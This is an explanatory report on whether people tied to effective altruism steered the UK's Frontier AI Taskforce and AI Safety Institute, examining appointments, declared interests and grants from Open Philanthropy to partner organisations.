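# Did effective altruists capture the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute?

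## What was alleged, and about which bodies?

In 2023 the British government built a small team of AI researchers inside the civil service to find out how dangerous the most capable AI models were. The team began in April as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the world's first state body of its kind, in November. That autumn journalists argued that people tied to effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford, were steering the new team and the prime minister's wider AI plans. In late December a columnist wrote that "weirdos", including effective altruists, had captured Westminster.

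### Effective altruism and why part of it fears AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Global health is the clearest example of the movement's reasoning. According to its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. A donor who values both lives equally would therefore send the money abroad.

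The same reasoning led part of the movement to focus on AI. Effective altruists look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. The leading AI companies want to build systems that match or beat people at every task, and if people then lost control of those systems, the damage could fall on every later generation as well as this one. That matters a great deal to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They worry most about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. By the movement's count, only a few thousand researchers work on keeping AI in line with human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making it more powerful. Many effective altruists still work on malaria or factory farming, and plenty of people outside the movement worry about AI too.

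The largest funder associated with the movement is Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). For most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for that foundation, according to its communications director in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion across all causes, and that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". If that is even half true, any government looking for AI safety researchers in 2023 was likely to recruit some whom Open Philanthropy had paid.

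The movement's other famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. He stood accused of fraud while the first British articles were coming out, so "effective altruist" was a loaded term in October 2023.

The allegation was also imprecise. EA has no membership roll, and according to its own introduction, anyone who applies its principles is taking part. So a "link" to EA may mean that a person professes the ideas, has worked for an EA organisation, has taken a grant from an EA funder, or merely worries about the same risk, which on its own is poor evidence of capture.

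### From Foundation Model Taskforce to AI Security Institute

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose systems trained on huge amounts of data, like those behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made a mostly economic case for the Taskforce, which would help spread the technology through the economy and build "sovereign" British capability. The money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was also an aim from the start. Donelan said the Taskforce would prioritise safe and reliable systems because the public and business would not otherwise trust them.

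By June, safety research had moved ahead of growth and better public services among the Taskforce's aims, and much of the later argument is about why. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a tech investor, as chair, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus for the coming months would be safety research in the run-up to a global AI safety summit, which Britain would host that year. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

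The Taskforce took its new name on 7 September. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and ministers told both Houses on 19 September, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the change acknowledged the Taskforce's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". In the same statement, they kept the April aims of strengthening British AI capability and delivering uses for the public sector. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" and announced seven advisers, a handful of researchers and its first partner organisations. It was nonetheless part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose top civil servant was responsible for its spending and whose ministers answered for it in Parliament.

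The trade press raised no concerns about this at the time. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* neutrally describes the recruits from industry, academia and national security, and does not mention effective altruism. It also reports that the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce the same week to push for laws protecting workers. The complaint that the government was focusing on the wrong risks did not depend on anyone's ties to effective altruism.

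Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to Donelan (2023) in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Four days later, Hogarth (2023) reported that the Taskforce had eleven partner organisations and had tripled the capacity of its research team. The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the government launched the institute on the second day. Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board also stayed. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described a remit ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute took on the safety half of the Taskforce's original mission, while the growth half, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capability, stayed with DSIT, according to Markson (2023) in *Government AI taskforce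 to become an institute*.

In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government could not ignore them.

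### What the critics wrote

Laurie Clarke's article in Politico Europe, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", came out on 14 September 2023, a week after the Taskforce changed its name. The headline is about influence on the prime minister's AI plans as a whole and does not mention effective altruism, although the article's web address does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the article for the point that existential worries "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control over AI and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. Byline Times referred readers to it for concerns about the Alignment Research Centre (ARC), a non-profit with a role in the Taskforce's work, and about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda.

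The most detailed case came from The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy, data and disinformation. It published its investigation in two versions on 30 October, two days before the summit. The version for a general audience, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, is fairly careful, claiming mainly that the Taskforce "risks being unduly influenced by private interests" and contains "adherents" of effective altruism. The longer report on The Citizens' own site is blunter. It calls the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and attributes the summit's focus on far-off rather than immediate dangers to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy".

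The Citizens' theory is that two influences combined. It holds that large AI companies gain from talk of distant catastrophe, because it distracts from their present failings and helps them keep out competitors, and that EA supplies ideas, people and research money that promote the same concern. The theory may be right, but it is hard to test, because either influence might have been enough to put existential risk on the agenda without the other.

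The investigation discusses four people, but only two chiefly for their EA ties: Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Taskforce and co-founder of ARC, and David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher. The complaint about Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the advisory board, concerns investors from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The complaint about Yoshua Bengio, a well-known AI scientist, mostly concerns Google's donations to his Montreal institute. The Citizens left out the other four advisers, three of whom were national security officials. It also called Krueger "core to the taskforce", although the Taskforce had said only that he would be working with it while it scoped its research programme before the summit.

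The Citizens had evidence about people's backgrounds: their grants, former jobs, blog posts and, in one case, a shared house. It had no minutes, emails or witnesses showing that any of this changed a decision, and it ended most of its findings by asking why the government had picked these people. The government is partly to blame for these gaps, because DSIT did not respond when the reporters asked how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial stake in OpenAI, where he used to work.

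The word "capture" comes from the online magazine Spiked. On 28 December, Andrew Orlowski (2023) wrote in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." The article is a polemic against the political class in general, and it never mentions the Taskforce or AISI. Orlowski's "weirdos" include effective altruists, but also followers of the other beliefs that the philosopher Émile P Torres and the researcher Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism, among others. He also includes people who want AI to go faster. He singles out EA for fuelling the hype with its supporters' money, which he puts at some $500 million.

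Orlowski's best evidence is a before-and-after comparison. The government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 dealt with existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages, but by June 2023, he writes, it had apparently become the most pressing issue. He attributes this to "tech-bro advisers". The change is real and needs explaining, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, which would have made most governments reconsider AI with or without advisers. He also quotes an unnamed Whitehall insider who said that doubting the new consensus could end a career. That would be serious if true, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence for it.

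These pieces make different complaints, so they don't corroborate one another. The Citizens thinks AI is doing grave harm now and wants the government to deal with it. Orlowski thinks the danger is science fiction and the technology overrated, and counts the new AI rules among the follies of the year. They agree on little except that ministers were listening to the wrong people. By September 2026, officials in the Trump administration were also attacking effective altruism by name, which Nolan and Forlini describe as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

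### Presence, influence and capture

A public body is captured when an outside group's hold over it leads it to serve that group's aims instead of its public purpose. That is a far more serious charge than saying that some effective altruists work there, but the two claims are easy to confuse.

Presence is the simplest part to establish. It takes a name, a role and a documented tie, which can all be found in official announcements, grant records and people's own writings. The kind of tie still matters, because someone who took a research grant may not share the funder's views. So does the total number of people, since one adherent among seven advisers is a smaller share than one among two.

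Influence means that a decision came out differently because these people were there. Drafts, minutes or officials' testimony would show it best, but without them, dates can at least rule some claims out. The government announced its turn to safety research on 18 June and did not name Christiano or Krueger until 7 September. They may have given advice before then, but their appointments cannot have caused a shift that had already been announced, so anyone who blames EA for it has to look at whom Sunak was listening to in the spring. They also have to consider other explanations, including ChatGPT and the AI companies, which, as the AI Now Institute points out, spent 2023 insisting that they were extremely concerned about safety.

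Capture requires more than influence. The group must also have a hold over the government, something it could give or take away: money, future jobs, or expertise that the government could not find elsewhere. And the public body must have put the group's wishes ahead of its public purpose. That last condition is hard to test because AISI's official purpose overlaps so heavily with what safety-minded effective altruists want. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) commits it to "advanced AI safety for the public interest" and to minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances, goals that an effective altruist worried about AI might also have chosen. When the institute checks whether a model could help somebody make a bioweapon, it does what ministers set it up to do and what EA funders would like to see done, so the check is no evidence either way.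 Cases where the two sets of aims differ are more useful. If AISI neglected a danger that ministers had told it to study because its EA-linked staff found it uninteresting, that would suggest capture, while dropping work those staff cared about because a minister said so would count against it.

A critic can reply that the capture happened earlier, when somebody decided what the purpose would be. This charge is coherent and probably the most serious one available. It is also mainly about Downing Street. Evidence for it would have to show who briefed Sunak between April and June 2023 and what he would have done without them.

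## Who ran and advised these bodies, and what ties did they have?

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, from September 2023, names twelve people who led, advised or worked for the taskforce, not counting ministers and the staff of partner organisations. The twelve include the chair, Ian Hogarth, who wrote the report. Two of them, Paul Christiano and David Krueger, had themselves worked for or taken money from effective altruist organisations. Christiano is the only one whose own writings the critics cited as showing support for effective altruism.

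| Person | Post in September 2023 | Documented tie | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Wrote in support of EA; advised Open Philanthropy | Stated adherence, employment |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Open Philanthropy grant to his institute; signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development | Funding of his institute, shared concern |
| Matt Clifford | Advisory board, vice-chair | – | – |
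| Matt Collins, Anne Keast-Butler, Alex van Someren | Advisory board (national security) | – | – |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board (medicine) | – | – |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Warned that AI could destroy humanity; signed the same letter | Shared concern |
| David Krueger | Consultant on the research programme | Grants from EA funders; freelance mentor for the careers charity 80,000 Hours | Funding, employment |
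| Yarin Gal | Research director | – | – |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | AI adviser to the technology secretary | – | – |
| Ollie Ilott | Civil-service director | – | – |

A dash means that neither The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) nor the shorter version in Byline Times reported a tie to effective altruism. Someone marked with a dash may still have had ties, because the reporters looked closely at only four of the twelve.

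### The advisory board

Three of the seven advisers held national security posts. Collins was a deputy national security adviser, Keast-Butler ran the intelligence agency GCHQ, and van Someren, a former venture capitalist, was the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Stokes-Lampard was a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Clifford was helping to organise the summit as the prime minister's representative and chaired ARIA, a state agency that funds high-risk research. The other two, Bengio and Christiano, were AI researchers.

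Christiano's tie to effective altruism is the best documented. According to The Citizens, he had backed the movement on its own platforms and on his blogs, and in 2017 he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI. He was also an obvious choice because he had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and co-founded a research centre on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

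So one adviser in seven had a documented commitment to the movement, but that adviser, Christiano, was one of the board's two AI researchers. Hogarth described the board similarly to a House of Lords committee on 12 September, with Bengio and Christiano representing AI research and Keast-Butler and Collins representing national security (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, was unlikely to challenge Christiano on alignment. Bengio could have, but neither researcher was a sceptic about the danger of AI, and Bengio had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

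The UK government consulted a wider range of experts for its main publication before the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). The expert reviewers included Bengio and Christiano, but also six others, among them Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The reviewers only commented on the paper, and it did not represent their views. Still, Narayanan's inclusion suggests that the government was not trying to select only people who shared effective altruists' concerns about AI.

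### What Hogarth believed

Hogarth probably mattered more than any adviser, because he led the hiring and reported to the prime minister. Two months before he took the job, he set out his views in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*.

He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He wrote that such a system could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He described a dinner in February 2023 at which an AI researcher told him that AI able to do any human task was possible "from now onwards". He went home, thought about his four-year-old, and became angry that a few private companies were making decisions for everybody without democratic oversight. He had signed the pause letter. He also proposed a highly secure facility called the Island, which would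 be the only legal place to try to build God-like AI. He cited Cern, the particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of the work.

Hogarth's essay never mentions effective altruism, though an effective altruist worried about AI could have written most of it. The Citizens and Byline Times were both looking for effective altruists, and neither calls him one. The reasons he gives for his concern are his child, the companies' lack of accountability and the poor state of the science, and people can have those reasons without being influenced by effective altruism. He also wrote that AI's present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive" and that governments should tackle both urgently, which differs from the position the critics attribute to "doomers". The published evidence shows only that he shared a concern with part of the movement.

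The essay does show that Sunak's government knew Hogarth's views when it chose him, as he had just warned of human extinction in a national newspaper. He was also an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, with a small stake in Anthropic. The UK government has published the arrangements for managing those interests, which date from his appointment on 14 June. Once in office he sounded more like an official. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he said the Taskforce would put near-term risks first, such as cyber-attacks and engineered pathogens.

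### The first staff

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had paused his PhD in April to advise Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety.

Neither version of the investigation mentions Rajkumar, although he was in the department while the government was turning towards safety. Hogarth did not specify which decisions Rajkumar influenced or when, and his praise is not evidence of any tie to effective altruism. But the board did not yet exist that spring, so a reporter investigating how safety rose up the agenda would have done better to start with Rajkumar, who was the minister's adviser.

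Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's civil-service director, came from Downing Street, where he had led the prime minister's domestic private office. He had earlier run COVID strategy at the Cabinet Office and managed teams working on Brexit. Yarin Gal, the first research director, headed a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his post as associate professor. Working in the city where effective altruism began does not amount to a tie to the movement.

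Krueger's role is less clear. Byline Times described him as "one of only two 'expert researchers'" on the Taskforce, the other being Gal. They were the only two senior academics the government named as working on the research, but the description is misleading about the team as a whole, because Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee five days after the announcement that he had ten people with "real frontier expertise". The business news site BusinessCloud, in its coverage of the announcement, said Krueger had a "consultative role" while the Taskforce planned its research.

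"Consultative" probably understates Krueger's role in shaping the early team, however. The same article said that he and Gal would build the research team together. He also stayed well past the summit, when his task was supposed to end. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, thanked him in February for "a brilliant six months" and said that he was returning to academia and to advocacy around AI safety. The Citizens called him "a very prominent figure in the effective altruism movement", but based this on grants and his mentoring for 80,000 Hours, neither of which establishes whether he accepts the philosophy.

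Some of the other early researchers came from Microsoft and DeepMind, and some from three AI safety research organisations: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Hogarth did not publish the researchers' names or how many came from each employer, so the list does not show what share of the team came from safety organisations, or what the researchers thought about charity or the far future.

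### Who led the institute from 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, the day The Citizens published its investigation, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced two senior recruits. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, would work on evaluating AI's effects on society. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any task.

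Chowdhury, who worked in the field critics thought the government was neglecting, had left by February. Hogarth wrote that they had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. The same report announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would loosely replace her by leading the work on societal impacts.

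It also announced Geoffrey Irving as a research director. Irving had worked on AI at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is best known for "debate", an approach to aligning AI systems that are more capable than people. He was the hire Hogarth was proudest of. The previous July, a potential recruit had told Hogarth that the Taskforce might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth does not link Irving, Summerfield or Gal to effective altruism in his account of them.

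Leung rose furthest. By May 2024 she was chief technology officer, and the technical team had more than 30 people (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). In August 2025 Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser, and she split her time between Downing Street and the institute (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). She replaced Clifford, who had left for personal reasons (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). Clifford called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser" (UKTN, *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister*, 2025).

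Jade Leung has the closest documented tie to the movement among the institute's later leaders. It is odd that the 2023 investigation doesn't mention her, though the timing may explain it. According to GovAI's profile, *Jade Leung*, she helped found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. An older biography on the OECD's website, *Jade Leung*, adds that she was advising start-ups "which aim to improve the long-term future". Longtermists would be comfortable with that phrase, but so would many people who have never heard of longtermism. Her tie is through past employment, and she doesn't profess effective altruism in either profile.

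At the end of September 2026 Leung gave up both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a separate body at the centre of government. Governments of both main parties have wanted her advice, and Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, said he was "delighted" that she would continue.

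Ilott later directed the institute and, as director, signed *Our First Year* with Leung. He now leads the separate AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In late November 2026 the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, neither of whom was named in the 2023 investigation. They signed the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

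Over the whole period, more of the senior figures are known to have worked at OpenAI than to have called themselves effective altruists. Christiano, Leung and Irving had all worked there, and of the three only Christiano is on record as professing effective altruism. If past employment is grounds for suspicion, there is at least as much reason to suspect the influence of AI companies, the other group in The Citizens' theory.

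### Why a small field produces so many ties

Very few people could do this work in 2023. Hogarth and a co-author surveyed the leading AI laboratories for their 2021 report on the industry and found fewer than 100 alignment researchers in total. According to figures in Hogarth's essay, about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment. Outside the companies, much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Anyone who had spent a few years on AI safety had therefore probably worked for or been funded by one of a handful of organisations.

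Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the qualified researchers had some tie to effective altruism. If Hogarth had picked his first ten researchers at random, the chance of getting at least one with such a tie would have been about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). If half the field had a tie, the chance would have been about 99.9%. We should therefore expect a few EA-linked people on the team even if nobody was trying to put them there. To show favouritism, a critic would need to compare the share in the team with the share in the field, and the 2023 investigation gives neither figure.

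Hundreds of people applied to join the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to BusinessCloud, but personal networks also helped with recruitment. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's second progress report that AI researchers there had been "telling their network to join", without the Taskforce's knowledge. This was ordinary professional enthusiasm, but referrals tend to bring in people who know and resemble those already inside, so a team that starts with one outlook can keep it without anyone planning to.

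The Taskforce's relatively low pay also favoured recruits who were worried about AI risk. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that his recruits could earn ten times as much in the private sector. He had assured TIME that money was no barrier, because "a community of researchers" had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. By the end of October he was calling recruitment the Taskforce's hardest challenge so far, and wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The people most likely to give up nine-tenths of their potential salary to work on AI risk are those who think the risk is very serious, so the government would have got a worried team even if effective altruism had never existed.

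The method did attract skilled people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. The institute also advertises openly. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's jobs board was inviting expressions of interest in a research director's post.

All this is a good answer to the charge of a plot, but it does little to answer the complaint that the people involved thought alike, since a team can be narrow by accident. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, made that complaint to Hogarth in September 2023 without mentioning effective altruism. The witnesses had been praising the Warnock report, which helped Britain decide how to regulate embryo research. Harding pointed out that Mary Warnock "was a philosopher, not a biologist", and that the advisory board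 had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She told Hogarth that he seemed to be building "a single-discipline task force".

Hogarth asked for patience, saying he was only 11 weeks in and would be adding to the board. He cited Stokes-Lampard as a voice from outside AI and security, and said that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to do nothing. This was reasonable for a team with seven weeks to prepare for a summit. He had arranged for the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on governing new technology, to join on secondment and develop tests of AI's social effects. But the security officials he kept citing specialised in harms the Taskforce had already decided to study. They could help it study cyber-attacks better, but were unlikely to ask whether it should study discrimination in welfare decisions instead.

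The institute won over at least one prominent sceptic, though he had no role in it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had mocked the pause letter and called people with Hogarth's worries "doomers", said in a statement Hogarth published that he hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field "rife with wild speculations".

Hiring from both companies and non-profits may not have widened the range of views much either. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that many leading proponents of AI treat the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. If that is right, a team drawn from AI laboratories and safety charities could debate how to make such systems safe without anyone asking whether they have to be built. Dropping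 Christiano from the board would not have fixed this, and the board would still have had no ethicist.

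## Where did the money come from, and whose interests were at stake?

The Taskforce's initial £100 million was public money, and its spending went through DSIT's accounts under the usual Treasury controls, according to its first progress report. Effective altruist donors therefore had no control over its budget. Any influence their money had came from their funding of the organisations the Taskforce worked with and the researchers it consulted.

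Open Philanthropy hoped to influence what governments did. According to its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, it funded research on how to govern AI and work to get good ideas "actually implemented by companies, governments, and other actors". Many charities want the same thing, and it isn't sinister, but the critics were right to ask where the grants went.

### The eleven partners

By the end of October 2023, Open Philanthropy had funded at least seven of the Taskforce's eleven partner organisations. The grants with known dates total almost $60 million, some of it spread over several years. Four of the partners (Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Trail of Bits) were commercial firms. Open Philanthropy had funded all of the other seven except the Collective Intelligence Project. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 pause letter, gave that project a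 $150,000 grant (*Collective Intelligence Project*, 2023). The Ford Foundation, which has no obvious connection to effective altruism, gave it $100,000 (*Core support for the Collective Intelligence Project*). The Taskforce was choosing partners from a small field, as it was with recruits.

Apollo Research is the critics' best example, although the Taskforce announced its work with Apollo too late for their articles. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* records a grant of about $1.5 million for start-up costs in June 2023, partly so that Apollo could find ways to detect deceptive AI models. By the end of October, Apollo was helping the Frontier AI Taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI. A donor worried about deceptive AI had helped create a supply of experts on it, and the government used the experts it could find, without anyone having to lobby a minister. A donor with other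 worries could have funded experts on those instead.

Other grants are weaker evidence. Gryphon's grant was for collecting data on laboratory safety, according to Good Ventures' *Gryphon Scientific*, and it dates from three years before the Taskforce existed. RAND, a large think tank, had worked for the American government since the 1940s and would have existed without Open Philanthropy. However, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* shows that RAND's president could spend the first gift of $5.5 million as he chose.

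The Center for AI Safety received about $12.5 million in twelve months, starting with the $5.16 million recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*. The last payment, in October 2023, was an "exit grant" to cover about a year of running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy was winding down its support just as the centre started working with the British government, which makes it less likely that it was relying on the centre to steer the Taskforce.

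ARC Evals, the model-testing team of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, raised a more ordinary conflict of interest. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* records $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy over two years. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023) lists a larger sum, $3.2 million, that the Fund recommended for the team in early 2023. The Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names the donors in that round as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute. On 7 September Hogarth announced Christiano as an adviser and ARC Evals as a partner in the same report. He promised that all appointments would comply with DSIT's normal conflicts policy, but didn't explain what that meant for an adviser whose own organisation was a partner.

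| Partner | Dated grants from Open Philanthropy, to October 2023 | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $9.42m (2021), $10.7m (August 2022) | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | $5.5m (April 2023), $10.5m (October 2023) | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.16m (November 2022), $1.43m (February 2023), $4.03m (April 2023), $1.87m (October 2023) | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| OpenMined | $28,320 (April 2022), $6m (September 2023) | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
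| Gryphon Scientific | $2m (May 2020) | Good Ventures |
| Apollo Research | $1.54m (June 2023) | Good Ventures |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC Evals) | $265,000 (March 2022), $1.25m (November 2022) | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |

The table leaves out two Open Philanthropy grants without clear dates: $5.3 million more for Redwood, made after August 2022, and $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work.

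Neither of the Taskforce's progress reports gives a price for any partnership. The October announcement, reproduced in SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), calls the deals with Advai, Gryphon and Faculty "contracts", so the government presumably paid those three. The Citizens complained about public money being "funnelled into private enterprise", which is a fair concern but a different one from the complaint about effective altruism. A partner that depends on a government contract has a reason to please the government, and so has less influence over it.

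Secondments could have brought private money into the Taskforce's work more directly, because seconded staff sometimes stay on their original employer's payroll. The Collective Intelligence Project's two founders were seconded to the Taskforce, but Hogarth did not say who would pay them.

### Grants to Krueger, and Christiano's housemates

The Citizens' report lists five grants from "EA bodies" for David Krueger, totalling $2.34 million. At least $450,000 of this was for research at the University of Cambridge rather than personal income. Open Philanthropy sent its $250,000 to the university, through Cambridge in America, to support his work over four years. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes its $200,000 grant as money for PhD students and computing at his new laboratory.

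The largest item, $1 million from Open Philanthropy, is plausible. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Krueger, under Cambridge, among 24 recipients who shared $16.6 million in April 2022. It gives no individual amounts, but an equal split would have been about $690,000 each. The other recipients include professors at Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley, and the grants don't show that they were all effective altruists. The Citizens is the only source for the remaining $890,000. The Citizens' total may be too low, because it omits $140,050 that Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its collaboration with Krueger.

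Funding for a researcher's laboratory can still affect their judgement, because it pays for the students and computers that an academic career depends on, and the donor can decline to renew it. That is a reason to declare it. But the funding does not make Krueger the movement's employee, and the word "bankrolling" in The Citizens' heading suggests something closer to that.

The $30 million grant to OpenAI was much larger, and it tied the movement's main funder to a leading AI laboratory. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in March 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this partnership than from OpenAI's use of the money, because it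 thought only organisations at the front of the field could make safety research respectable and put it into practice.

It also disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. The Citizens reported in 2023 that Christiano had lived with Karnofsky, which the funder had published six years earlier. Conflict-of-interest rules exist for ties like these, but the decision concerned a private donor's money and came long before Britain had a taskforce. It is relevant mainly because it shows how closely the movement and the AI industry had grown together.

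### Hogarth's and Clifford's shares

Hogarth's conflicts were financial, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) dealt with them more thoroughly than the 2023 coverage might suggest. Four of his holdings fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. Anthropic and Stability AI build AI models, while Conjecture and Lakera work on making them safer or more secure. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He kept shares in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from them. He also sold his investment in Faculty, which DSIT considered out of scope even though Faculty became one of the Taskforce's contractors.

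Hogarth had to accept the shares' price as of June 2023, when he became chair, however much they had risen by the time he sold. He therefore couldn't profit if his own announcements helped raise the price. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a stake in.

The declaration omits the buyers, amounts and dates of sale. Hogarth kept his job at Plural, a venture capital fund, on condition that he took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He promised not to share inside information with outside interests, but outsiders can do little to check whether he kept that promise.

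The disclosures about Clifford leave a bigger gap. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists forty direct investments, including one in the defence AI company Helsing. It also sets out fifteen detailed conditions for his job as AI opportunities adviser, which began in January 2025. For example, he could not make new investments in AI companies or take part in any public procurement decisions. But it contains no such conditions for his work on the 2023 summit or his seat on the institute's advisory board. He may have agreed to some privately, but the public could not see them in 2023, when critics were raising questions.

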